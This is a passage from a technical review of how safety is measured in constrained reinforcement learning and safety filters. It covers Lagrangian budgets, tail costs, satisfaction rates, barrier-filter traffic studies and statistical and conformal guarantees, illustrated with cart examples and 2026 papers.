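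The robot's final behavior depends on when training stops. Many versions of the method also cap the multiplier. With a cap of 0.5 the robot settles on the careful route, and with a cap of 2 it stands still. In *Safety as a Budget*, a study of models that answer questions about images and text, Han (2026) proves that if the measured cost stays above the budget under every policy, the multiplier goes to its cap, and the cap determines the outcome instead of the budget. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the resulting policy, since it assumes a budget that can be met.

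A safety filter's solver can report that its problem is infeasible, but Lagrangian training returns a policy either way. A rising multiplier may mean that the budget is infeasible or only that training has not run long enough. In one of Han's runs with a 5% budget, training ended after 80 steps with the estimated rate still at 9% and the multiplier still climbing. In a run of 120 steps, the multiplier settled. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) raises the possibility that infeasibility is more likely when the constraint is learned from data.

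### Four meanings of "safe"

A policy that meets its budget can still be dangerous. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of episodes and 200 in the other 10%. Its average cost is 20, so it satisfies a budget of 25, although one episode in ten costs eight times the budget. The multiplier falls because the average is below the budget, and it would fall by the same amount if every episode cost exactly 20. Most episodes can even exceed the budget. A policy that costs 26 in 96% of episodes and nothing in the rest averages 24.96.

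Researchers use "safe" for at least four different claims:

| Claim | Formula | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Every step is safe | c = 0 at every step, with probability 1 | No violation while the assumptions hold |
| A whole episode is safe with high probability | P(no unsafe step) ≥ 1 − δ | Any number of unsafe steps in a share δ of episodes |
| Expected cost is within budget | E[C] ≤ d | Small violations in every episode, or rare episodes with very large ones |
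| Reward shaping, with no constraint | maximise E[R − wC] for a fixed weight w | Any violation that earns enough reward |

An expected-cost budget implies a useful guarantee for whole episodes only when it is very small. The probability that an episode contains an unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode ensures that at least 95% of episodes have none. A budget of 25 gives no useful bound, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A guarantee for whole episodes also doesn't imply a low expected cost. A policy that is safe in 95% of 1,000-step episodes could be unsafe at every step of the rest, which would average 50 unsafe steps per episode.

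Discounting weakens the link further, because training often gives later costs less weight, by a factor of γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same violation at the start. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove that the resulting loss in the per-episode guarantee shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. They trained a humanoid robot and a drone with a small expected-cost budget because constraining the probability of a violation directly tended to stall learning.

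Reward shaping has no budget, so its results depend on the penalty's weight. In one of the humanoid tasks, a well-chosen weight did about as well as the constrained method, but Mestres and colleagues found that the right weight varied greatly between tasks and saw no clear way to choose it in advance. Tomilin and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, using the same basic learning algorithm. When costs were subtracted from the reward, the average cost stayed below 25 in seven tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. With the Lagrangian version, it stayed below 25 in seven, eight and eight tasks, though rewards were low. These counts use the average cost over 128 test episodes, so they don't show how bad the worst episodes were.

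### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured exactly that in October 2026. They tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and the budget was 25. For each trained policy they ran 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. All five algorithms ran on the simplest task, in which a robot drives to a series of goals among hazards:

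| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Across the nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO on the simplest task met the budget on average. The other eight combinations violated the expected-cost constraint itself, which is a more basic problem than an acceptable average hiding high-cost episodes. A later test shows that second problem more clearly. When a robot had to push a box, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8, less than a third of the budget, but its worst episodes averaged 76.

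Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint in 38 training runs:

- Feasibility gating predicts where the robot can still avoid a violation, and pursues reward only there.
- Budget as state tells the policy how much of the episode's budget is left, and penalises it once the budget is gone.
- A tail-driven multiplier responds to the high end of recent episode costs instead of their average.
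- A quantile critic predicts the range of future costs for each action and penalises the upper end.

None of them worked. As the constraints became stricter, reward fell toward zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 on the simplest task and between 200 and 420 on a button-pressing task. The results leave open whether no policy can earn a good reward within the tail budget or whether these methods failed to find one, the same ambiguity as between Run 3 and Run 2 of the cart.

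Simulated running robots with a speed limit could meet the same budget. A method that penalises the predicted tail of the cost kept the worst tenth of episodes within 25 in every training run for three of four robots, and in four of five runs for the fourth. Some ordinary Lagrangian methods also succeeded when given a lower internal budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the tail only if episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. For one of the running robots, every test episode was within budget. On the button-pressing task, at most 7% of episodes were safe and had a high reward. The explanation is plausible, but some other difference between running and navigation tasks could be responsible, because at least one method controlled the tail in each running task and none did in any navigation task. Most results also rest on three training runs, and each run's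 tail figure was calculated from ten episodes.

### How often and by how much

A policy's record also depends on whether one counts violations or measures their size. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two measures for policies that adapt to a new task using the history of their own attempts, without further training. The baseline, Safe AD, learns to do this by imitating a teacher's records. The new method, A-Lag, uses the same kind of network but makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. It weights that prediction by a multiplier, which rises after an episode over budget and falls after one under budget.

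Excess cost is the average amount by which episodes exceed the budget, counting episodes within budget as zero:

excess cost = share of episodes over budget × average overshoot in those episodes

Two running tasks show how the measures can disagree:

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | about 2.2 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | about 2.2 |
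| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 12.3% | about 20 | about 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 15.8% | about 13 | about 2.0 |

In Ant, A-Lag roughly halved the share of episodes over budget, but the excess cost stayed the same because each overshoot was twice as large. In HalfCheetah, it exceeded the budget more often but by less. The average cost alone would have favoured A-Lag in both tasks. Compared with leaving the multiplier at zero, using it lowered the share of Ant episodes over budget from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23.

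The share of episodes that exceed the budget is the better measure if any overshoot breaks the machine, while excess cost is better if damage grows in proportion to the overshoot. Neither measure comes with a guarantee here. Kwon and colleagues prove that, given the same history, a higher multiplier never raises the expected predicted cost of the next action, but they state that this does not ensure that the policy meets the budget.

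### The case for budgets

Some requirements limit an average rather than constrain each state. For example, a delivery company might want its robot to make no more than one emergency stop per hundred trips on average. No individual stop breaks that rule, so a barrier function on the robot's state cannot express it. The designer can still use a barrier function to limit the total within one episode by adding the running total to the state.

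A budget can also be met when a hard constraint cannot. If 10% of the cart's runs start like Run 3, no controller can prevent every collision, but a budget of 15% collisions is feasible. The designer has to choose the cost carefully, because if every collision has a cost of 1 regardless of speed, braking in Run 3 does not lower the cost, and a policy rewarded for speed would hit the wall at 4 m/s instead of 2.45 m/s.

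Small violations may be tolerable too. In one of the tasks of Tomilin and colleagues, a violation counts for more the further a walking robot's foot lands inside a hazard zone, so grazing the edge counts for little. An average is a reasonable summary when harms are small and add up, as with wear on a motor, but a poor one when a single episode can injure someone.

Expected-cost budgets can also come with proven guarantees. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove for one method that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the designer knows enough to choose a starting policy that meets the budget with a margin under every plausible model of the system, so the designer must establish before training that the budget can be met.

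Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes a language model on human preferences, sets the same kind of budget for the expected harm score of the model's answers. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that a limit on the average guarantees nothing about rare, severe outputs, and they constrain the whole distribution of harm scores instead. Han shows how a measurement error can make a budget infeasible. Han gave a small model budgets of 10% for harmful answers and 10% for refusing harmless requests, but the automatic scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the refusal budget would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The refusal multiplier kept rising even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests, and this pressure against refusing weakened the effect of the harm budget. On test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers,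 the model gave harmful answers 8.9% of the time without a budget, 7.6% with the faulty scores and 4.8% with corrected scores.

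## Satisfaction rates: what is counted and what is left out

Papers often sum up the behaviour of a relaxed controller in one percentage, such as "safe in 98% of cases". This is a satisfaction rate:

satisfaction rate = cases that pass ÷ cases counted

A satisfaction rate depends on which cases the authors count and what they count as a pass. A case can be a control step, an episode, a starting state or a single constraint. A rate of 98% might therefore mean that a car broke its distance constraint for 1.2 seconds of every minute, or that it crashed on one trip in fifty.

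### Scoring the three cart runs

The relaxed cart filter shows how much these choices can change the result. If Runs 1 and 2 each last 10 seconds and Run 3 ends on impact after 1.55 seconds, the total is 21.55 seconds. The filter used slack for 1.23 seconds in Run 1, 2.18 seconds in Run 2 and all of Run 3.

| Rule for success | Cases counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The relaxed program has a solution | All time | 100% |
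| The original barrier condition holds | All time | 77% |
| The cart is at most 1 cm past the wall line | All time | 100% |
| The cart is not past the wall line | All time | 80% |
| The cart avoids the wall, with a tolerance of 1 cm | All runs | 2 of 3 |
| The cart avoids the wall, with no tolerance | All runs | 1 of 3 |
| The cart avoids the wall, with no tolerance | Runs that start feasible | 1 of 1 |
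| The original barrier condition holds throughout | All runs | 0 of 3 |

All eight scores describe the same three runs. The first is 100% by design. Only the last matters for the safety proof, which requires the barrier condition to hold at every moment.

With the 1 cm tolerance, the cart satisfies the wall constraint 100% of the time, even though it hit the wall at 2.45 m/s in Run 3. That run ends at impact, so it adds 1.55 seconds in front of the wall and none behind it. Ending the run early also affects the 77% score, which falls to 55% if the missing 8.45 seconds count as violations. Extending Runs 1 and 2 to a full minute raises the score to 96%, because a cart that has almost stopped needs hardly any braking.

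Run 2 ends 2 millimetres past the line, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the tolerance. A designer can justify a tolerance by building it into the filter, for instance by enforcing a distance of 1 cm from the wall and counting only contact as a failure. Choosing the tolerance after seeing the results is harder to defend.

Even the 77% satisfaction rate depends on whether the barrier condition is checked against the commanded braking or the cart's actual motion. Once the cart in Run 2 is stationary past the line, the condition requires braking of 0.002 m/s². The filter issues that command, but a stationary cart cannot slow down. If the condition has to hold for the actual motion, the last 3.36 seconds of Run 2 fail and the satisfaction rate is 61%.

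A squared penalty leaves a little slack at every intervention, so a count of steps without slack also needs a threshold. The filter intervenes almost all the time in these runs, so a strict count would be near zero. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), which uses such a penalty, warns that positive slack does not prove that no safe action existed.

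The score of "1 of 1" excludes Runs 2 and 3. Excluding Run 3 gives a fairer picture of the filter because no controller could have saved the cart. In Run 2, however, full braking would have stopped the cart in time. If the denominator covers every start from which the brakes could prevent a collision, the score is one of two.

The satisfaction rate also depends on how fallbacks are counted. A hard filter that switches to full braking at the first infeasible moment succeeds in two of three runs if a stop by fallback counts as a success, and in none if any use of the fallback counts as a failure. If all the time after the switch is left out, only the first 0.62 seconds of Run 1 remain, and the barrier condition holds for 100% of them. Discarding runs in which the solver fails also raises the rate, because it removes the hardest cases. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in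 Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) states that its fallback determines what the quadrotor does when the program has no solution, but does not extend the guarantee to those cases.

### A traffic study with several measures of safety

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee report collisions, lost guarantees and fallbacks side by side in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (November 2026). They tested filters for cars that follow learned driving policies and exchange their positions and routes by radio.

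Their own filter uses what they call a backup-horizon control barrier function. At each step, the software predicts what would happen if every car braked fully while steering along the centre of its lane, until all of them stood still. Along this prediction it computes the margin of each constraint, meaning the distance to another car or to the lane edge minus the required clearance. The smallest margin is the backup value B. The filter requires

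B(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) × B(current state)

where λ is the share of the backup value that one step may use up. For the cart, B is the reserve p − v²/2. Run 2 starts with a reserve of 0.3 metres. With λ = 0.5 and steps of 0.1 seconds, it may lose at most 0.15 metres in the first step, so the filter makes the cart brake at about 0.5 m/s².

Xu and colleagues call a state certified if all margins and backup values are non-negative. Full braking never lowers the backup value, so it always meets the condition from a certified state, and the next state is certified too. The filter is therefore recursively feasible. It compares every predicted margin with a share of the smallest one, so it cannot reject a backup that works, whereas the backup barriers described earlier can, because they impose an inequality at every moment of the manoeuvre.

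With λ = 1, the condition becomes the check in model predictive shielding, but the new filter responds to a rejected action by looking for a nearby one that passes. Its quadratic program uses slack only to find a candidate. A separate check without slack tests that candidate against the exact conditions. If the candidate fails, the software tries up to three repairs and brakes if none passes. This fallback is certified because braking always passes the check.

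For the comparison, Xu and colleagues took ten learned policies that collided often and ran each with every filter on two maps of Aachen, a roundabout with 16 simulated cars and an intersection with 12. Three one-minute runs per policy and map gave 60 runs per filter. An agent-step is one car during one control step.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps |
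|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Five one-step filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 for each | – |
| Backup barrier with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| New filter, but with an equal split between cars | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| New filter, one program for all cars | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 |
| New filter, simplified car shapes | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 |
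| New filter | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

The one-step filters look only as far ahead as the first position the current action can affect. They needed slack in 18–59% of steps, and each of their collisions followed a step with an infeasible program. One of these filters used the exact shapes of the cars and still had 0.61 collisions per kilometre, whereas the new filter had none even with simplified shapes. The short look-ahead therefore explains the collisions better than the geometry does.

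Infeasibility and collisions are closely linked here partly because the simulator moves the cars with the same equations that the filters use for prediction. In such a simulator, if a one-step condition on the true margins holds at every step, the margins stay non-negative, so a collision can only follow a step where the condition failed. Other experiments lack this property, and in Kim's simulations of a robot with momentum, collisions were far more common than reported infeasibility.

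The filters without collisions differ widely in the other two columns. At the shield's rate of 65.7 fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps, 16 cars would fall back to braking about 630 times a minute, compared with about 32 times at the new filter's rate. The shield's guarantee held throughout, so these fallbacks were not dangerous. They also barely affected traffic flow, since 1.18 cars per second reached their exits with the shield and 1.20 with the new filter.

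The backup barrier with a fixed horizon and the new filter have the same results for collisions and fallbacks, and differ only in the middle column. In 14 of the backup barrier's runs, there was at least one step from which the predicted braking manoeuvre would have broken a clearance. The same happened in 4 runs of the new filter when Xu and colleagues changed it only to split the allowed loss of margin equally between two cars. An equal split limits each car against the other's predicted braking path. If both cars depart from their predictions at once, together they can use up more margin than the condition allows. The unmodified filter measures both movements along one common direction, so they cannot add up to more than the limit.

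### What the traffic figures leave out

In these columns, a collision between two cars counts twice and contact with a lane edge counts once. A car that collides reappears elsewhere and the run continues, so it remains exposed to further crashes, whereas a crash in Run 3 of the cart cuts that exposure short. Xu and colleagues define the certified set by their own margins and braking manoeuvre for every filter. A run that leaves this set has lost that certificate, but another manoeuvre might still have been safe.

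The exact check accepts errors of up to 0.4 millimetres. Over many steps, these errors could lower the guaranteed margin by at most 4 millimetres for a lane edge and 8 millimetres for a pair of cars. The required clearances are 2 and 10 centimetres, so the tolerance does not weaken the claim about collisions.

Every run also began in a state from which the cars could still avoid a collision, so the 60 runs include no case like Run 3. The simulator uses the same equations as the proof, so the "0 of 60" result confirms that the software works as designed but does not test whether real cars follow those equations. The theorem covers only the sampling instants, which are 0.1 seconds apart.

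Xu and colleagues trained the policies further with the filter switched on, which lowered the share of actions changed by the filter from 13.7% to 6.1%. In a later stage of the study, they replaced 1,264 recorded human-driven vehicles on the roundabout with filtered policies, over a total of 115 kilometres. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds.

The recordings covered only periods without pedestrians or cyclists, and all the simulated cars shared their positions and routes. The filter also does not encode right of way. In one recorded scene, a policy entered the roundabout just ahead of a circulating car, which had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. The human driver in the same position had waited. Most drivers would object to the policy's manoeuvre, but it broke none of the encoded constraints, so no safety count includes it.

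### Violations per opportunity

A robot that does very little has few chances to do something unsafe, so it can score well per episode or per step. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, correct for this by counting opportunities. Their benchmark monitors simulated robot arms in kitchen and tabletop tasks, using rules in temporal logic. One rule says that after grasping an object, the robot must hold it stably until release. Each grasp triggers the rule, and the robot then either fulfils or violates it. For each rule they report

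violations per trigger = V ÷ N
unsafe time per trigger = U ÷ N

where N is the number of triggers, V the number of violations and U the number of time steps spent in violation. After a violation, the monitor waits until the robot has recovered and then starts checking again, so one episode can contain several violations. Short grace periods filter out simulator noise, which amounts to a tolerance in time.

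Huang and colleagues tested seven robot policies on 90 tasks from two suites, with 50 attempts per task, running each policy only on tasks it could handle. Collisions and unsafe contacts were the most common violations. On the more complex suite, releasing objects so that they fell or rolled was about as risky per trigger, although it came up far less often. Cross-contamination, such as touching a clean bowl after raw food, was the worst category by duration. Which problem an engineer would fix first therefore depends on the measure used.

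Cross-contamination violations ranged from 1.15 to 1.96 per trigger. The rate can exceed one because a single contact with raw food starts an obligation that lasts until the robot has cleaned up, and the robot can break it many times before then. A rate above one cannot be a probability, so subtracting it from 100% would not give a satisfaction rate.

Counting per trigger has a limitation too, since it leaves out how many triggers occur. Suppose one robot drops 5 objects in 100 grasps and another does the same job in 20 grasps but drops 2. The first has the lower rate, 5% against 10%, but drops more objects. The total matters more to the owner of the objects, while the rate is a better measure of how reliable each grasp is.

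The benchmark also compares safety with task success. Failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones, so success is some evidence of safety, but successful attempts contained violations too. In plating and serving tasks the relation was reversed, with about 0.10 violations per trigger in successful attempts and 0.06 in all attempts. Some robots apparently completed the task through unsafe contact. These results depend on perfect knowledge of object positions and contacts, which is available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

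### How other papers count

Papers on safe reinforcement learning differ most in how they define a safe episode. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an episode as safe only if every state satisfies every constraint. It tests each method on 10,000 episodes, 1,000 for each of ten separately trained policies, and also reports the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst policy. The worst policy's rate is useful because nine policies at 100% and one at 90% still average 99%. *SB-TRPO* (2025) is similarly strict, defining "safety probability" as the share of episodes with zero cost.

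*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* uses a looser rule. Its "safe goal count" includes every episode in which the agent reaches the goal with a total cost of at most 5. Each step in a hazard cell adds 1, so an episode with five hazardous steps still counts as safe. By this measure, the paper's method succeeds in about 70% of episodes in the one-room version of its test and in over 30% with three rooms. The paper recommends the count because extreme outliers do not distort it, which makes algorithms easier to compare. However, the worst episodes may matter most, and the count does not distinguish an episode with 6 hazardous steps from one with 600.

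Other rates describe violations during training, not how often the finished policy fails. Belouadah and colleagues report the share of training rounds in which the average cost exceeds the limit, excluding the first 30% of training. Tomilin and colleagues add up how far the average cost exceeds the budget during training, so zero means it never did. Both measures matter if the robot trains in the real world, where violations do real damage.

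A large relative reduction in violations can still leave a high violation rate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, present a new way to adjust the Lagrange multiplier that reduces safety violations "by up to 74%". The figure matches one setting in a simulated racing car test, where the violation rate during training fell from 79.3% to 20.4%. For finished policies in a swimming task, they report violation rates of 12% and 14% with the new method and 28% and 38% with an older one.

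A headline can also combine several versions of a method. Chzhen and Donti (2026), in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections*, train a network to move infeasible answers into the permitted set, and write that it succeeds "close to 100% of the time". Their main results table covers a difficult set made of two separate crescents:

| Version | Quadratic objective | Linear objective | Distance objective |
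|---|---|---|---|
| One decoder network | 96.8% | 83.5% | 88.3% |
| Two or three decoder networks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The claim fits the versions with two or three decoders, which turn the network's internal code back into an answer. With one decoder and a linear objective, about one answer in six was infeasible. The single-decoder version did best in most of the other experiments, so a user would have to know in advance which version suits the problem. Chzhen and Donti say that the method has no hard guarantee and intend it for uses where speed matters more than strict feasibility. They measure the robot navigation tasks by average cost per episode, which cannot be compared with these percentages.

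### Which papers report slack or infeasibility

Among papers that use a filter program, *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) has one of the clearest tables. It has separate columns for success, unsafe runs, the lowest barrier value, feasibility of the program, steps with active slack and the number of interventions. The feasibility column alone would not have shown the effect of removing a constraint on how much sideways acceleration the tyres can deliver. The program stayed feasible at 100% of steps, but the share of steps with active slack rose from 0.16% to 2.77%, and the lowest barrier value fell from +0.29 to −0.05, so the vehicle left its learned safe set.

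*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) also scores the physical outcome, how far the robot intrudes into its required safety distance, separately from how far it misses the filter's condition. The second score is averaged only over steps where the program is infeasible, so a robot with one small shortfall gets the same score as a robot with a thousand equally small ones. Telling them apart would also require the number of infeasible steps.

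Some papers describe infeasibility without counting it. Tayal and colleagues, for example, write that their learned filter "rarely becomes infeasible". *SQ-CBF* (2026) reports that its filter eliminated the numerical infeasibility seen with an earlier method. It also reports success in all ten trials of each of two experiments with a real robot arm, though ten trials are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

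Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, plot average constraint violation against cost for their method and several others, including a barrier filter. They suggest that errors in the learned barrier limit the filter's performance. Their main text gives no slack or infeasibility figures for the filter, so readers can't tell from the plots how much infeasible programs contributed to its results.

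These papers are a small, hand-picked sample. They show that each of these practices exists, but not how common it is.

### Are outcomes enough?

A passenger has reason to care about collisions but not about slack. By that standard, the fixed-horizon backup barrier in the traffic study did as well as the new filter. Both had zero collisions and the same rate of fallbacks, and even the 14 runs that lost their certificate finished without a collision.

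This reply has considerable merit. Measuring outcomes does not require trusting the filter's own model, and it catches failures that a record of slack misses, such as the late crossing of the wall line in Run 2 and the unsafe episodes in the experiments of Tayal and colleagues. A certificate can also be too cautious. In Run 1 the barrier condition fails for 1.2 seconds, although the cart could have stopped in time at every moment.

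The traffic study allows a rough test of whether losing the guarantee affects outcomes. Every filter that had collisions left the certified set in all 60 runs, and no filter that stayed inside the set had any. But filters often left the set without a collision, so leaving it is a poor predictor of a crash in any single run. This happened in the 14 runs already mentioned and in 19 of 20 longer training runs with the fixed-horizon barrier.

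In the worst case, the predicted braking manoeuvre fell 1.21 metres short of the required margin. If the cars had needed to brake at that moment, the proof would not have guaranteed that they avoided a collision. No such emergency happened to occur in the simulated minutes, but one might have occurred in a different minute of traffic.

The cart shows how a modest change in starting position can change the outcome near the limit. With a tolerance of 1 centimetre, Run 2 counts as a success, but the run that started 25 centimetres closer to the wall counts as a failure because it ended 7 centimetres past the line. The barrier condition fails from the first instant in both runs, so reporting the slack would have given a warning in Run 2 even though it counted as a success.

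Outcome measures also cover only the outcomes someone chose to record. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a robot could put the right food in the right bowl and count as successful even if it had contaminated the bowl on the way. A measure of task success does not include that contamination, though it would matter to the people eating from the bowl.

Whether collision counts are sufficient evidence depends on the claim. If a company claims that its cars rarely collide in traffic like the test traffic, collisions per kilometre are the right evidence, and slack is an engineering detail. A safety guarantee also covers untested situations. To support one, the company has to show that the conditions of the proof held, which it cannot do with a collision count, even if the count is zero.

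## Statistical guarantees: what a finite number of tests can support

A collision count can still support an upper limit on how often the system fails, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof. Establishing this limit requires enough independent test runs under the conditions of later use, and a definition of failure fixed before the tests. It does not require a barrier function or a model of the machine.

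### From a clean record to an upper limit

Suppose a controller completes n independent episodes without a failure. If its true probability of failing in an episode is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, derives the same formula for patients. The limit for 300 clean episodes is 0.99%. Kim's settings with no collisions in 100 trials support a limit of 3%, and ten successes in ten trials with a robot arm support a limit no lower than 26%.

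When some episodes fail, the exact method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the failure probability p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. Engineers can also use this calculation as a pass-or-fail test. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) gives the following thresholds for showing, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of episodes are unsafe. The last three columns follow from the binomial formula.

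| Episodes | Unsafe episodes allowed | Chance of passing if true risk is 5% | If it is 3% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 19% | 74% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.6% | 28% | 95% |
| 300 | 8 | 3.4% | 45% | 99.6% |

A controller with a true risk of 3% meets the requirement but fails the 300-episode test more often than it passes. Running more episodes mainly helps good controllers pass. The smallest possible test is 59 episodes with no failures, according to a formula for this case in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026).

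The 95% confidence level means that a controller whose risk is 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that 95% of the controllers that pass have a risk below 5%. If a company tested a hundred controllers with a risk of 5% each, about three would pass the 300-episode test and be wrongly certified.

The formula also assumes that episodes are independent and drawn from one fixed distribution. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to learned policies, draws a new starting state and new noise for every episode. Control steps within an episode don't count as separate tests, because each step starts where the previous one ended. The 60 clean runs in the traffic study came from ten different policies on two maps, so they don't give a limit of 3/60 for any one policy.

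### Margins from past errors

Testers can also use data earlier in the process, to choose the safety margin inside a filter. Conformal prediction does this without assuming any particular distribution of errors. To get a margin that the next error exceeds with probability at most α:

1. Record n past errors, meaning differences between what the model predicted and what happened.
2. Add +∞ to the list and sort it.
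3. Take the kth smallest entry, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

The method assumes that the past errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors. With 19 past errors and α = 5%, k is 19, so the margin is the largest past error, and the new error has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. With only 18 past errors, k is still 19, so the margin is the 19th entry on the list, which is +∞.

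For the cart, the error could be how far the actual braking falls short of the command. With a margin m, the barrier condition becomes a ≥ 2v − p + m. If the shortfall is at most m, the cart's real motion still satisfies the original condition.

This covers one new error, but an episode contains many. The usual way to cover them all is a union bound, which divides the allowed failure probability among the steps and constraints. For an episode of 100 steps with one constraint and a total allowed failure probability of 5%, each step gets 0.05%. With fewer than 1,999 past errors, the method then returns an infinite margin. No action satisfies a constraint with an infinite margin, so the filter would be infeasible at every step. Kushwaha and Biron found that the required margin was infinite for all six of their cart-pole and quadrotor tasks.

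A tester can avoid the union bound by recording only the largest error in each episode. Nineteen episodes are then enough to set a margin that covers the whole of the next episode with 95% probability, provided that episode comes from the same distribution.

### How a margin changes the errors it was meant to cover

That proviso usually fails for a safety filter. Suppose the cart's brakes deliver 10% less than commanded, and the calibration runs never braked harder than 0.2 m/s². The largest recorded error is 0.02 m/s². When the filter later brakes at 1 m/s², the error is 0.1 m/s², five times the margin. The recorded errors were accurate, but they came from a policy that braked more gently.

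The dependence is also circular, because the margin changes the actions and the actions change the errors. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a conformal margin makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay at zero or above. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. A calibration policy that holds u at −0.3 for two seconds is safe from every start between 0 and 1, because x only grows. These runs give a 90% margin of about 1.34. With this margin and a barrier gain of 0.5, the filter applies a positive u, which the model predicts will raise x but which actually lowers it. With probability one, the system leaves the safe set and its error exceeds the margin.

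The model in this example has the wrong sign, and the same error can arise when a model is fitted to data. Kushwaha and Biron found it in their fitted quadrotor model, where the estimated effect of one motor had the wrong sign.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee by changing the policy in rounds. After measuring the errors of the current policy, they calculate how much the next policy could increase them and add that amount to the margin. With a chosen confidence over the calibration data, each new policy keeps the system safe for a whole run with probability at least 1 − α. The calculation requires limits on how fast the dynamics and the policy can vary, and the calculated increase grows exponentially with the length of the run. The theorem also assumes that, at every state, some permitted action meets the barrier condition with the larger margin. This assumption fails in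 Runs 2 and 3.

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of cruise control, distinguishes between covering the model's errors and keeping the car safe. A margin that covers the errors makes the car safe only if the action finally applied also meets the tightened constraint, including at steps where a fallback chose that action.

Another approach, used in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), is to adjust the margin during operation with a rule that becomes stricter after each miss and slightly looser otherwise. This tolerates changes in the distribution, but it controls only the long-run share of misses, so the misses could all occur in the one minute when the machine is near a person.

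### The Koopman filter study

Kushwaha and Biron measured how these problems affect a filter around a learned policy. Their filter uses a Koopman model, which describes the machine by a longer list of features than its state, chosen so that the list evolves almost linearly. The filter can then remain a quadratic program even when the machine's own equations are nonlinear. For each encoded constraint, it requires

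predicted next h + slack ≥ (1 − η)h + ρ

where ρ is the margin and η the share of h that one step may use up. The slack has a linear penalty, so with a large enough weight it is zero whenever the constraints can be met.

The theorem covers one step. If the slack is zero and the true next value of h falls short of the prediction by at most ρ, then h keeps at least the fraction 1 − η of its value and stays non-negative. Safety over an episode requires both conditions at every step. If the constraint is already violated, the theorem only ensures that the violation doesn't grow.

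Kushwaha and Biron set each margin to cover 95% of the errors of the policy that collected the data. On the policies that training produced, coverage fell as low as 3% for a quadrotor and 0.2% for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The main cause was how they had collected the data. A trained policy had flown the quadrotor with only a little added noise, so the state accounted for about 97% of the variation in the motor commands. The fitting procedure could not separate the effect of a command from the effect of the state that prompted it.

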